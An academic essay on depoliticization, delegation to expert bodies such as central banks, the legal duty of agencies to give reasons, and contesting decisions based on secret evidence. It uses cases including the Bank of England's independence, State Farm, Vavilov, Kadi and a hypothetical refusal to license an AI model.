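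Colin Hay's account is broader. He defines politics as "the capacity for agency and deliberation in situations of genuine collective or social choice" (quoted in Leighton, *Why We Hate Politics by Colin Hay*). An issue is most political when government deals with it. It becomes less political as it moves to the wider public sphere, which for Hay includes independent central banks, then to private life, and finally to the realm of necessity, where people think nobody can do anything about it. Pollution, for example, moves from government to private life when ministers stop regulating it and ask shoppers to buy greener products. Hay thinks most movement since about 1980 has been in this direction, and that it explains much of the public's disenchantment with politics. People have little reason to vote if the winners no longer decide the things they care about.

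In *Why We Hate Politics*, Hay (2007) also blames public choice theory, which assumes that politicians and officials pursue their own interests. Economists used this assumption to argue for independent central banks, and Hay thinks voters have since come to believe it. The more they believe it, the more rational it is to disengage. This is awkward for Pettit, whose case for commissions also starts from what politicians will do to get re-elected. He needs to claim only that elections tempt politicians on certain questions, but a public that hears this about electoral boundaries, interest rates and prison sentences may well conclude that politicians are self-interested in general.

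Both theories have weaknesses. *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism* objects that Hay attributes depoliticization mostly to people's beliefs, without explaining why those beliefs won out or who had the power to spread them. Wamsley finds that Burnham conflates two theories. The first, that particular politicians delegate to avoid blame, makes testable predictions. The second, drawn from Marxism, holds that every capitalist state has to keep economic questions apart from politics. It is useless for judging any particular expert body, because it would apply equally to a country that delegated nothing.

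### The Bank of England in 1997

On May 6, 1997, five days after Labour won a general election, the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. Labour's manifesto had promised to free monetary policy from short-term political manipulation, but had not said that the Bank would set rates. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, a nine-member committee votes on the rate. The chancellor sets the committee's inflation target and appoints four of its members from outside the Bank. The Treasury can overrule the committee in extreme economic circumstances, subject to Parliament's approval.

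The timing fits Burnham's theory well. Brown raised the rate to 6.25 per cent on the day of the announcement, and the committee then raised it five more times, to 7.5 per cent by June 1998. People with mortgages paid more, but the chancellor had not made those five decisions. He still controlled the Bank's aim because he chose its target. Burnham attributed this way of governing to changes in international finance. Buller and Flinders (2005), in *The domestic origins of depoliticisation in the area of British economic policy*, add domestic causes. An obvious one was that voters remembered the economic crises of earlier Labour governments.

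But Brown also gave up the power to cut interest rates before an election, which a purely self-interested chancellor would want to keep. His decision is just as consistent with the economists' reason for independence, that investors would not trust a politician's promise of low inflation.

Leighton recalls that Brown liked to cite the Bank's independence as proof of his democratic credentials. Hay argues that this confuses two ways of giving away power, because handing a decision to experts does not give citizens more say in it. In *Why Westminster must put its house in order*, he names Brown as the architect of much of Labour's depoliticization and calls for ministers to take tough decisions themselves.

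Hay is right about the distinction, but the change made monetary policy more open in one respect. Before 1997 the chancellor set interest rates after monthly meetings with the Bank's governor, and from 1994 the Treasury published the minutes. The new committee published each member's vote, and MPs could question the members about their votes. The public could therefore learn more about why rates had changed, although it could no longer vote out the people who had changed them.

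### Blame and turnout

Burnham's mechanism depends on voters blaming politicians less for decisions they have delegated. Oliver James and colleagues tested this in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (2016), an online experiment with 1,000 people about badly maintained streets in England. They told one group nothing about who managed the repairs, and told each of the others that local politicians, a unit inside the council, or a private firm under contract managed them. People who were told that politicians were in charge blamed them more than people who were told nothing. People who were told about the council unit blamed politicians less than those told that politicians were in charge, but people who were told about the private firm did not.

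So delegation can shift blame, but not every kind does. A council unit is also much less independent than a central bank, and repairing potholes is a different task from setting interest rates.

In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher found a clearer effect in a laboratory game. The first of four players could give everyone five points, or give nine each to himself and a second player and one each to the other two. He could also let the second player choose. When the second player chose the unequal split, the losers mostly punished him and largely spared the first player. First players also delegated much more often when the losers could punish someone. Because the second player gained from the same split as the first, the game is a good model of a government that picks a body likely to do what the government wants, but a poor model of a boundary commission, whose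 members gain nothing from an unfair map.

Evidence for Hay's claim about participation is harder to find. Turnout in British general elections fell from about 71 per cent in 1997 to 59 per cent in 2001, as his theory would predict. But it had recovered to about 69 per cent by 2017, when the Bank still set interest rates and had gained new powers over the financial system. Other things also affected turnout. Many voters in 2001, for instance, expected an easy Labour win and so had less reason to vote. A proper test would measure participation in many countries before and after they delegated important decisions, and compare the changes with those in similar countries that did not delegate.

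### Post-democracy and hollow parties

The sociologist Colin Crouch is less concerned with ministers than with the companies that influence them. He coined the word "post-democracy" by analogy with "post-industrial". A post-industrial society still has factories, but its energy has gone elsewhere. In *Five minutes with Colin Crouch* (Carrigan 2013), he says that a post-democratic society keeps all its democratic institutions, but they become a "formal shell" while small circles of politicians and business people make the decisions that matter. He thought Western countries were moving towards this condition, but did not claim they had reached it.

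Crouch (2020), in *Post-democracy after the crises*, gives two main causes of post-democracy. Globalization moved major economic decisions to levels that national electorates cannot reach, and the divisions of class and religion by which people used to place themselves politically lost their meaning. Parties then had to find voters through advertising and market research, and companies with money and access filled the gap. This charge differs from Burnham's, in which politicians act knowingly, because nobody needs to have planned any of this.

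Crouch's best example is the European debt crisis. In 2011 the Greek and Italian parliaments had hardly any choice but to vote in prime ministers acceptable to the International Monetary Fund, the European Central Bank, the European Commission and a group of leading banks, because their countries would otherwise have received no help. Crouch concedes that this account is too simple, since the governments that fell themselves had doubtful democratic credentials.

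In *Ruling the Void*, the political scientist Peter Mair (2013) argues that party politicians became a professional class that withdrew into the institutions of the state, which offered more security than fickle voters did. Citizens withdrew at the same time by leaving parties and not voting, and each side's withdrawal gave the other less reason to stay involved. Parties that no longer represented anyone in particular could not easily justify making decisions themselves, so governments came to rely on impartial evidence and proper procedure, and handed more decisions to unelected bodies. On this account, expert bodies are mostly a symptom of the parties' decline, although each new one also gives people less reason to join a party.

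According to Stir to Action's *Ruling the Void*, Mair used the formula "judges + NGOs = democracy" to sum up the new idea of democracy that Western governments promoted in developing countries. This is uncomfortably close to Pettit's list of the people who contest decisions on citizens' behalf. Pettit also requires elections, to bring forward policies that people want, but Mair argues that elections between hollow parties no longer do this. If Mair is right, decisions can still be contested on citizens' behalf, but citizens are losing the means to get the policies they want proposed.

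Neither theory shows that abolishing expert bodies would help. Crouch now thinks he focused too much on moments when professional politicians lose control of the agenda to groups of citizens, and neglected the institutions that protect democracy the rest of the time. He took those institutions for granted until xenophobic movements began to attack independent courts and the rule of law. *The Undemocratic Dilemma* argues that central banks, agencies and international institutions have weakened legislatures, but that governments need some of these bodies to perform as well as the public expects.

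### Telling protective from self-serving delegation

Delegation can benefit politicians and still be justified. A party that expects to lose the next election may set up a fair boundary commission to limit its losses, and that motive does not make the boundaries less fair. Pettit judges a body by whether it serves public reasons and whether people can control it. The founders' motives are still a useful warning sign, because a government that wants to avoid public scrutiny of a decision has little reason to make it easy to contest.

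A first test of the charge is what the politicians gave up. A governing party loses an advantage when it lets a commission draw the electoral map, but it loses nothing when it hands over only unpopular decisions. The Bank of England's independence falls in between, since Brown gave up the power to cut rates before elections but also avoided the blame for raising them.

A more revealing test is how the body behaves when its decisions would hurt the government. Australia's Reserve Bank raised interest rates on November 7, 2007, less than three weeks before a general election. The prime minister, John Howard, had won the previous election partly by promising to keep rates low, and he lost this one. The bank also raised rates during the May 2022 election campaign, and the government lost that election too. These decisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that ministers secretly keep control.

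These cases do not answer Crouch's charge, because a bank can defy ministers and still favour lenders. Researchers could test the charge by examining whom the bank's officials meet and, as in Adolph's study of central bankers' careers, where they work next. They could also check whether the bank misses its inflation target in both directions, as an impartial bank should. If it usually erred towards low inflation and high unemployment, and blamed each miss on bad luck, borrowers and workers would have good reason to suspect a bias.

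The Conservatives opposed the Bank's independence at first and accepted it in 2000. This agreement between the parties is only limited evidence that independence favoured neither side, because if Mair is right, politicians of all parties share an interest in avoiding blame. Support from groups that often lose from the Bank's decisions would be much stronger evidence.

### Urbinati's three criticisms

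For the political theorist Nadia Urbinati, good motives would not be enough to justify depoliticization. In a 2010 article she attacked what she calls "unpolitical" democracy, naming Pettit and Rosanvallon among its defenders. Her abstract, reproduced in Anti-Democracy Agenda's *Unpolitical Democracy* (2010), calls their position "criticism from within" because it comes from supporters of democracy. She makes three criticisms.

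The first is that they use deliberation against democratic procedures, above all voting and majority rule. Discussion before a vote helps citizens decide, but in Pettit's sentencing commission, discussion among appointees replaces a vote in parliament. Pettit himself says that the deliberative and democratic parts of the ideal often conflict, and he is prepared to give up the vote when they do. Urbinati thinks this gets democracy wrong, because majority rule gives each person's judgement equal weight whether or not it produces the best policy.

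She also objects that their conception of democracy is negative, because neither Rosanvallon's oversight nor Pettit's contestation lets people set a direction together. Rosanvallon saw some of this danger himself. One part of his book on counter-democracy is titled "Unpolitical democracy", and its chapters deal with the sense of powerlessness and the temptation of populism. Pettit can reply that citizens in his model also vote, but their votes decide less as more decisions go to commissions.

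Her third criticism is that if the judge becomes the model for all political judgement, taking sides starts to look like a fault. A judge ought to be impartial and applies a standard that neither side chose, usually to something that has already happened. Citizens deciding whether to build a road are choosing what to do next, and they disagree about what matters. A court can establish whether the planners followed the law, but no impartial standard determines whether the town should prefer quiet or jobs.

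Her later work explains why this matters to her. According to *Democracy and Opinion* (Bíba, 2024), she thinks democratic citizens have two powers: "will", which takes effect in laws and official decisions, and "opinion", the informal public argument that influences them. Unpolitical democracy damages opinion by treating public argument as a method for finding the truth.

These criticisms are strongest against the sentencing commission, because people disagree about what punishment is for, and weakest against boundary commissions, which protect the equal votes that Urbinati cares about. In a 2024 essay, Urbinati writes that shielding lawmaking from partisan politics would impoverish democracy, "yet some insulation is needed". She and Pettit therefore disagree mostly about how much insulation is needed, and on which questions.

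Pettit could reply to all these critics that a decision stays political as long as people can openly challenge it. Hay's own definition of politics as the capacity for agency and deliberation supports this reply. By that definition, a regulator that publishes its reasons and has to answer objections may keep an issue more political than a minister who decides in private. On this view, an issue drops out of politics only when people stop believing that anyone could decide it differently, and a successful challenge shows that a different decision is possible.

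Urbinati would probably answer that a challenge of this kind is political in the wrong way. A person who challenges a sentencing guideline before a tribunal has to show that the commission misapplied its brief. She cannot argue that the brief has the wrong aim, and the number of people who agree with her makes no difference. In an election she could argue about the aim, and the number of people who agreed with her would decide the result.

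This answer is right about tribunals, but contestation also includes campaigns to change a body's mandate. In 2022 Liz Truss promised to review the Bank of England's mandate while campaigning to lead the Conservative Party, so even a policy area delegated for twenty-five years can return to party politics. Pettit's reply works best where parliament must review a body's aims regularly and in public. Otherwise people can contest individual decisions for decades without ever discussing what the body is for.

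### Expert-led rules for AI

In *From Technocracy to Democracy*, Unver (2026) makes the same charge against the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Unver argues that three of the Act's instruments turn ethical choices into questions of technical compliance. The first is harmonised standards, which are detailed technical requirements. The law presumes that a company that follows them has met the corresponding legal duties. The second is voluntary codes of conduct, which invite companies to do more than the law demands. The third is regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision.

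The standards matter most, because they effectively fill in the details of the law. Suppose a standard must define when a program that sorts job applications is fair. It could require the program to select the same share of applicants from each group, or to make mistakes about each group equally often. A program often can't do both, and engineering does not determine which is better. Unver objects that industry representatives and technical experts settle such questions with little involvement from the people affected.

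Furendal reports in *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* that companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei, supply over half the members of the joint committee working on standards for the Act. He doesn't object to delegation as such, and mentions central banking as a precedent. He asks whether the experts are free of vested interests, whether they reason soundly from a wide enough range of expertise, and whether their authority is properly balanced against democratic accountability. He finds serious shortcomings in the European arrangements.

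A republican can agree with most of this. Companies that help write the standards for their own products are judging their own case, and Pettit objects to politicians drawing their own constituencies for the same reason. The voluntary codes differ because they delegate no public power and mostly leave companies with the discretion they already had.

Companies know the most about how their systems fail, so their seats on the committees don't prove that the standards are lax. Comparing early drafts with the final texts would give stronger evidence, because it would show whose amendments succeeded. Unver's proposals would make that easier. They include public records of the committees' deliberations, reserved places for representatives of the public interest, and citizens' panels in the sandboxes.

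Elected politicians still have some control. A standard gains its legal effect only when the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's official journal. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to the standard, but a job applicant whom the program has rejected cannot.

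## The duty to give reasons

Someone who wants to challenge a decision needs to know the grounds for it. Suppose a licensing office rejects a taxi driver's application. An official may have misread his driving record, or may be doing a favour for a rival firm. Unless the office explains its decision, the driver cannot tell whether the refusal was a mistake or an abuse of power. A duty to give reasons lets him check the stated grounds against his record and correct any mistake. It also means that a corrupt official has to find a ground that will survive checking.

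A duty to give reasons therefore provides the basis for contestation that Pettit requires and the information people need to apply his tough-luck test.

### Mashaw's argument

Lawyers usually defend the duty as a means to something else. Judges need to know why an official acted before they can review the decision, and the person affected needs to know whether going to court is worthwhile. Mashaw (2007), in *Reasoned Administration*, accepts both points but thinks they miss the main one, which is that giving reasons helps to make administration democratic. His argument runs roughly as follows:

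1. Officials have so much discretion that nobody can realistically describe their decisions as the will of the voters.
2. Their claim to authority is that they use power on the basis of knowledge.
3. The only evidence that they have done so is their explanation of what they decided.
4. Democracy treats each person as an end in themselves, so people need grounds for seeing a decision as a plausible way to pursue shared purposes, even if they disagree with it.
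5. Officials who give such grounds treat people as citizens, whereas coercion without reasons treats a person as "a mere object of the law".

If reasons mattered only for lawsuits, people who could not sue would have no claim to them. American law comes close to that position. A factory can challenge a safety order against it, but neighbours who want the regulator to enforce the rules usually cannot challenge a refusal, and often have no right to an explanation either. Mashaw's argument implies that the neighbours are owed reasons too. He answers the complaint that this would be too much work by quoting Justice Thurgood Marshall's reply that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist."

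In *Reason-Giving and Accountability*, Staszewski (2009) draws a similar conclusion from theories of deliberative democracy. He holds that a policy is legitimate to the extent that officials support it with explanations that free and equal citizens with different interests could reasonably accept.

A republican can use most of this but also needs an outside check on the experts. Pettit's imaginary committee, which reasons well but answers to nobody, would still dominate people even if it voluntarily published excellent explanations. Mashaw suggests that where courts should not intervene, administrators can police themselves through codes of conduct, and auditors and ombudsmen can oversee them. Oversight by auditors and ombudsmen fits Pettit's theory, but self-policing does not.

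### From proposal to court

The United States has developed the duty in most detail, mainly through the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency that wants to make a binding rule normally goes through four steps:

1. **Notice.** The agency publishes its proposal. Courts have added that the notice must foreshadow the final rule and disclose the data behind it, as Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, explains.
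2. **Comment.** Anyone may send in evidence and objections.
3. **Statement of basis and purpose.** The agency publishes the final rule with an explanation. The Act requires only a "concise general" one, but since the late 1960s courts have expected it to deal with the major issues, and they also require an answer to well-supported criticism.
4. **Review on the record.** Someone with a right to sue can ask a court to set the rule aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious". The court examines the record, which is the file of evidence, comments and explanations that the agency had when it decided.

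The second step, inviting comments, would be a formality without the third, which requires the agency to answer the serious ones. This requirement allows a small firm or a patients' group with a good point to force officials to address it.

Decisions about a single person or company follow different procedures, but courts apply the same test of arbitrariness to most of them.

### Reasons given at the time

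A court can test an agency's reasons only if the agency has to stand by them. The U.S. Supreme Court imposed this requirement in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the commission was considering plans to reorganise a utility company, the company's managers bought some of its preferred shares. The commission found no fraud or concealment, but it would not let the managers exchange these shares for stock in the new company, as other shareholders could. It said it was applying principles that courts had laid down for trustees.

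The Court held that those principles did not forbid the purchases. The commission's lawyers then offered a better argument, that its long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule. The Court agreed that the commission might have power to adopt such a rule. But the commission had not given this as its reason for the order, so the Court could not uphold the order on that ground.

Courts are more lenient with legislatures than with agencies. As *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* observes, the Supreme Court regularly upholds federal laws on grounds that Congress never stated. The *Chenery* opinion justifies the stricter rule for agencies on the ground that Congress gave the policy judgment to the agency, so a judge who supplied a missing policy reason would be making the policy in the agency's place.

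Justice Hugo Black dissented because he thought the commission's grounds were clear enough and the Court was just making it "use more words". Later events give his view some support, since the commission reconsidered the case, reached the same result with a fuller explanation, and won when the case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1947. Justice Frank Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent, wrote the 1947 opinion.

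The leading decision on what makes a choice arbitrary is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the government had ordered car makers to fit either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. It expected airbags in 60 per cent of new cars. By 1981 the manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent, and most of these belts would be easy to detach permanently. The safety agency concluded that the rule might save few lives for its cost of about $1 billion and repealed it, and insurance companies sued.

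The Court listed four marks of an arbitrary decision:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation contradicts the evidence before it.
- Its explanation is too implausible to reflect a difference of view or expert judgement.

The repeal had the second fault because the agency never discussed requiring airbags in every car. Its objection to detachable belts was a reason to stop accepting them, but it still believed that airbags worked. Lawyers defending the repeal gave reasons against requiring airbags, such as the difficulty of fitting them in small cars, but the Court refused to consider these reasons because they were not the agency's own. All nine justices agreed on this point. By five votes to four, the Court also found that the agency had dismissed the benefits of automatic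 belts too quickly.

This time the agency changed course. According to a later brief by the U.S. Department of Justice, the government adopted a rule phasing in automatic protection for all new cars from September 1986.

### Two refusals of a licence

The same test could apply to AI. Imagine a national agency that may refuse to license a model if its release would create a serious risk of mass harm that no reasonable safeguard would prevent. A developer applies. It offers a filter to block dangerous questions about biology, or, failing that, to restrict the model to approved laboratories. The agency might refuse in either of these ways:

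| Step | Refusal A | Refusal B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of risk | On a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, 30 of 100 untrained volunteers succeeded with the model and 10 of 100 without it | The same |
| Filter | Testers got round it within two hours | The same |
| Approved laboratories only | Rejected, because staff could share passwords and the developer has no way to detect this | Not discussed |
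| Conclusion | Licence refused | Licence refused |

Refusal A would probably survive review. A judge might think the danger small, but the agency has connected its evidence to the legal test and addressed each safeguard presented to it. Refusal B fails at the third step. The legal test is whether any reasonable safeguard would work, and the agency ignored one that the developer had proposed, much as the car-safety agency ignored an airbags-only rule.

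The agency's lawyer might tell the court that laboratory staff share passwords, which is the reason given in Refusal A. This could well be true, but under *Chenery* the court can't uphold the decision for a reason the agency didn't give when it made it. The court would send the decision back, and the agency could then issue Refusal A.

Although it has lost twice, the developer now knows that passwords are the obstacle, so it can apply again with a login that works only with a particular employee's fingerprint. If the agency refuses that too without a good explanation, it becomes much more reasonable to suspect that the agency never meant to grant a licence. This assumes that the agency can publish its test results safely, which may not be possible when they contain hazard information.

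### Europe and Canada

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. This duty covers legislation as well as administrative decisions, so it is broader than the American one, which does not require Congress to explain its laws. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives people the right to have a hearing, to see their own file and to receive reasons when EU institutions make decisions about them.

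In other ways the European duty is less demanding. Mashaw, writing about the article's predecessor, reports that EU courts require an institution to explain how it resolved the main issues of fact and law, but not to answer every objection. Most people also cannot challenge a general EU measure directly, because they must show that it concerns them individually. A fishing crew may therefore receive reasons for a Europe-wide rule but have no simple way to contest them.

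Canadian law starts from the individual decision. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to parents who turned out to be Russian spies living under false identities. Canada gives citizenship to almost everyone born there, but not to the children of diplomats and other representatives or employees of foreign governments. An official decided that this exception covered the children of spies and cancelled Vavilov's citizenship certificate. In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada found the decision unreasonable because the official had not dealt with strong indications that Parliament meant the exception only for families with diplomatic privileges and immunities.

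Before *Vavilov*, Canadian courts often looked at the outcome first and then asked whether the reasons could support it. Daly explains in *Vavilov and the Culture of Justification in Administrative Law* that they must now start with the reasons and ask whether these justify the outcome. *Vavilov* also requires officials to respond to the main arguments people make, and to explain themselves more fully when a decision could seriously harm someone. The Court did not require written reasons for every decision. But as *Vavilov and the "Culture of Justification"* (2020) points out, poor reasons can now defeat a decision even if a better explanation might have saved it.

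According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *The Standard of Review* (2019), two of the nine judges thought the new approach gave courts too much room to replace experts' decisions with their own. The worry is fair, since a judge who dislikes an outcome can nearly always find a gap in the reasoning. Mathews proposes a way to limit the problem in the United States. He thinks the judge's main task is to prevent domination, so courts should normally accept any reasonable explanation, and look harder only when a decision hurts people so badly that the agency may have disregarded their interests altogether. He would also let courts examine failures to act, because an agency can dominate people by neglecting them.

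### What judicial review achieves

Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, found that federal appeals courts upheld about 71 per cent of the agency decisions they reviewed in a sample from 1984, and about 81 per cent in one from 1985. They also found that challengers eventually obtained major changes in about 40 per cent of the cases that courts sent back to agencies. So *Chenery*, where the agency reached the same result again, and *State Farm*, where it did not, are both fairly typical. This success rate is hard to reconcile with Black's suggestion that courts merely make agencies write more.

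These figures are old and cover every kind of legal challenge, not just complaints about reasons. Counts of court decisions also can't measure what may be the most important effect, which is that an agency expecting to face a judge may drop a weak proposal before anyone sees it. Pettit calls this kind of control inhibitory.

A more troubling finding is that judges' votes varied with the party of the president who appointed them. Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein (2008), in *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, studied appeals court votes on decisions by the environmental and labour agencies. Democratic appointees voted to uphold 72 per cent of liberal decisions and 55 per cent of conservative ones, while Republican appointees voted to uphold 58 per cent of liberal decisions and 72 per cent of conservative ones. Evidence and argument still mattered, or the gaps would have been wider. But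 a challenger who lost before three judges from the other party would have some reason to suspect that politics affected the result.

Critics also argue that review "ossifies" rule-making, because agencies spend years preparing for every possible objection or give up on rules altogether. The best-known evidence is research by Mashaw and David Harfst on the car-safety agency. They found that after defeats in court, the agency largely turned from writing safety standards to recalling defective cars, which was easier to defend but did less for safety. Mashaw himself concedes that judges' demands for reasons may seriously impede regulation.

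Jason and Susan Webb Yackee tested the claim in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) on rules the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. They found little sign that ossification was a serious or widespread problem. Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that most such rules are minor, and that delay affects the few important and controversial ones. Both could be right, because long delays to a few major rules can be hard to see among many routine ones. Courts are also only one cause of those delays. The car-safety rule went through about 60 official notices, and much of the delay came from ministers and Congress changing their minds.

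### The law after *Loper Bright*

For forty years, American courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

The duty to give reasons survived *Loper Bright*. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* explains that when Congress has given an agency discretion, courts must still check that the agency stayed within its powers and reasoned properly in using them. Bolinder (2026) argues that courts must settle whether the agency had legal authority before asking whether it acted arbitrarily. In the licence example, a judge would now decide independently what "reasonable safeguard" means, but should still respect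 the agency's judgement about whether the filter works. This helps people who challenge an agency's reading of the law, but it also gives unelected judges more power.

Pierce sees two threats to the duty. One is that *State Farm* goes well beyond the wording of the 1946 Act, and most of the current justices say they follow the wording of statutes. When Congress passed the Act, courts would uphold a decision if a lawyer could suggest a plausible justification for it. The other threat is that presidents increasingly act in their own name. Pierce cites a count of 137 statutes that give presidents direct powers, and the Court has held that the Act does not apply to presidents. He wants courts to make them give reasons too, because otherwise each new administration could reverse the last one's policies without explanation. The Court still enforces the duty, as it did in a unanimous 2025 decision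 about electronic cigarettes.

Notice and comment are under more immediate pressure. An agency may skip them for "good cause", which means it finds that they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest (Congressional Research Service, *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, 2025). Some such exception is essential, because an agency like EASA should not have to spend two months collecting comments before grounding aircraft with faulty flight computers.

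Agencies regularly used the exception well before 2025. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a study by Congress's auditors, found that between January 2013 and January 2025 agencies issued two to ten major rules a year without a prior proposal, apart from the pandemic. During the pandemic, they issued 55 in response to COVID-19.

Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, describe a much broader retreat since then. They cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that about 31 per cent of final rules in the administration's first six months skipped the process. That figure covers minor rules as well, so nobody can compare it directly with GAO's. Their individual cases are more revealing:

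- In March 2025 the health department dropped a policy, dating from 1971, of consulting the public on rules about grants and benefits even though the Act did not require it.
- In April 2025 the energy department repealed a limit on water flow from showerheads, and gave no reason except that the president had ordered it to.
- In July 2025 the environmental agency postponed deadlines for limiting methane from oil and gas sites, and took comments only afterwards. Environmental groups sued. The agency issued a final version in December, and the court then dismissed their case against the original rule as moot, meaning that there was no longer anything for it to decide.

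In July 2026 an appeals court dismissed a similar challenge over steel plants. It reasoned that even if the agency had lacked good cause, the court could offer no useful remedy because a later rule had been made after public comment. This is a serious gap, since an agency can skip public comment, get the delay it wanted, and correct the fault before a judge rules on it.

The White House has also told agencies to repeal rules without public comment if recent Supreme Court decisions make them unlawful, though few have done so. A defender of this policy in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that an agency has only the power Congress gives it, so keeping an unlawful rule in force while the public comments is against the public interest. This argument would be persuasive if a court had already struck the rule down. Otherwise the agency is judging for itself whether the rule is unlawful, and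 comments are one way for it to learn that its judgment is wrong.

Some courts have refused to accept a presidential order as a sufficient explanation. Hart-Curran and Kranz report that a federal judge in Massachusetts rejected a freeze on wind-energy permits for this reason in December 2025. Such orders may become more common because the *Slaughter* ruling lets presidents dismiss the heads of most agencies. A person who wants to contest an order needs to know the president's reasons, but the law may not require the president to give any.

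### Reasons that hide the decision

Officials may decide first and look for reasons later. American courts normally refuse to question officials about what they were thinking, so an invented reason can succeed if it fits the record. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) was an exception. The commerce secretary said he had added a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights. Documents showed that he had wanted the question long before, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court rejected the explanation as contrived, but it could do so only because the challengers had obtained the documents.

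Reasons written after a decision still have some value. If the stated reasons survive a real test, the decision is at least defensible, whatever the official's motive. Pettit's tough-luck test makes a similar allowance for bad motives. Bad motives are more dangerous where several outcomes are defensible, because an official can then choose the one that helps a friend and still give good reasons for it.

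Technical language creates a different obstacle. The seatbelt dispute was partly about whether surveys of drivers who had chosen automatic belts could predict how everyone else would behave. Few motorists could have followed that argument, and the insurers who did had a financial interest in preventing injuries. A plain summary would let more people see what an agency decided, but testing the statistics still takes an expert willing to work for the people affected.

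The hardest problem is that agencies can present value judgments as scientific findings. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this "the science charade" in a 1995 article about toxic chemicals. Scientists may be able to establish how many workers will fall ill at a given exposure, but how many illnesses justify closing a plant is a value judgment. Wagner argued that agencies often claim science settled both questions, partly because judges defer to technical expertise. A duty to give reasons can therefore make officials less candid when their real reason is that they care more about jobs or safety than their predecessors did.

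Justice William Rehnquist's solution, in his partial dissent in *State Farm*, was to let a new administration reassess costs and benefits according to its own philosophy, as long as it stayed within the law. Mathews's lighter standard of review would likewise let agencies give a wider range of reasons. Agencies could then be more honest about their reasons, but "our voters prefer it" does not answer someone who says that a rule sacrifices her interests for no shared purpose.

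A better rule would require agencies to state what they found separately from how they weighed it. In Refusal A, the finding is that the model helped 20 more volunteers in every hundred to succeed. Calling that a "serious" risk is a judgement about how much danger to accept in return for the model's benefits. Engineers can check the finding, but a hospital that wants to use the model can dispute the judgement as well as any engineer.

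## Contesting decisions that rest on secret evidence

Engineers can check a finding only if they can see it. In the imagined case, the authority keeps its test results secret because they would also help an attacker. The conflict between contestation and safety comes from three claims:

1. To contest a decision, people need grounds specific enough to dispute.
2. When a decision concerns a dangerous capability, the most specific grounds describe how to use that capability.
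3. Publishing those grounds spreads the danger that officials are trying to reduce.

The second claim is true of only part of a typical decision. An attacker learns almost nothing from the legal test, the number of volunteers in the experiment, the safeguards officials considered or the weight they gave to hospitals' losses. The third claim depends on who receives the grounds. The developer already has the model and could find the dangerous answers itself, so sending it the questions adds little risk, but posting them online could add a lot.

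### Three kinds of secret

Hazard information is information that could help someone cause serious harm if published. Officials also withhold state secrets, which would damage a country's security or foreign relations if they came out, and trade secrets, which are valuable because competitors don't know them. Each justifies a different amount of secrecy:

| Kind | Example in the imagined case | Who must not see it | When secrecy should end |
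|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard information | The questions that get the model to explain a step in making a pathogen | Anyone who might use it, and therefore the general public | When it no longer helps an attacker, which may be weeks for a flaw the developer can fix and never for a pathogen |
| State secret | A spy's report that a terrorist group has tried the model | The group, and anyone who might warn it | When the spy is safe, which may take decades |
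| Trade secret | How the developer trained the model | Competitors | When it loses its commercial value |

One file may contain all three, and officials who mark the whole file secret will withhold too much. For instance, the developer's trade secrets justify keeping some pages from the hospital, but not from the developer. State secrets are the hardest for an international body to handle, because the country that supplied the spy's report may forbid the body to show it to anyone, including a judge.

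### The Kadi litigation

Most legal devices for dealing with closed evidence, which the person affected may not see, come from counter-terrorism. The best-known international case concerns Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe. On October 17, 2001, a committee of the United Nations Security Council added him to a list of people it associated with Osama bin Laden. Every state then had to freeze his money, and the European Union did so within days. Nobody showed Kadi any evidence. He had no UN court to appeal to, and he could get off the list only if a government took up his case and all fifteen committee members agreed.

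Kadi challenged the EU's freeze in the EU's own courts. In 2005 the lower court held that it had almost no power to review a measure the Security Council had required. The European Court of Justice reversed this on September 3, 2008. It held that an EU regulation must respect fundamental rights even when it carries out a UN decision, though it claimed no power over the Security Council itself. The EU had violated Kadi's rights to a hearing and to effective review because it had never told him the case against him. The court accepted that officials need not warn people before freezing their money, since they might move it, but said officials must give their grounds at the time or as soon as possible afterwards. It annulled the freeze on Kadi's assets but left it in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the violation.

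The European Commission then obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, read his reply and kept him on the list. The summary alleged, among other things, that a charitable foundation he had helped to set up had supported extremists. Kadi sued again and won in the lower court in 2010. On July 18, 2013, the Court of Justice upheld the result. It ruled that judges must check whether evidence supports at least one of the stated reasons, and that officials must supply that evidence. If officials say that security prevents them from showing something to the person, the judges must decide whether that is true, and may have a summary given to the person instead. The court found one reason too vague to answer. The others were specific enough, but the Commission had produced nothing to support them against Kadi's denials.

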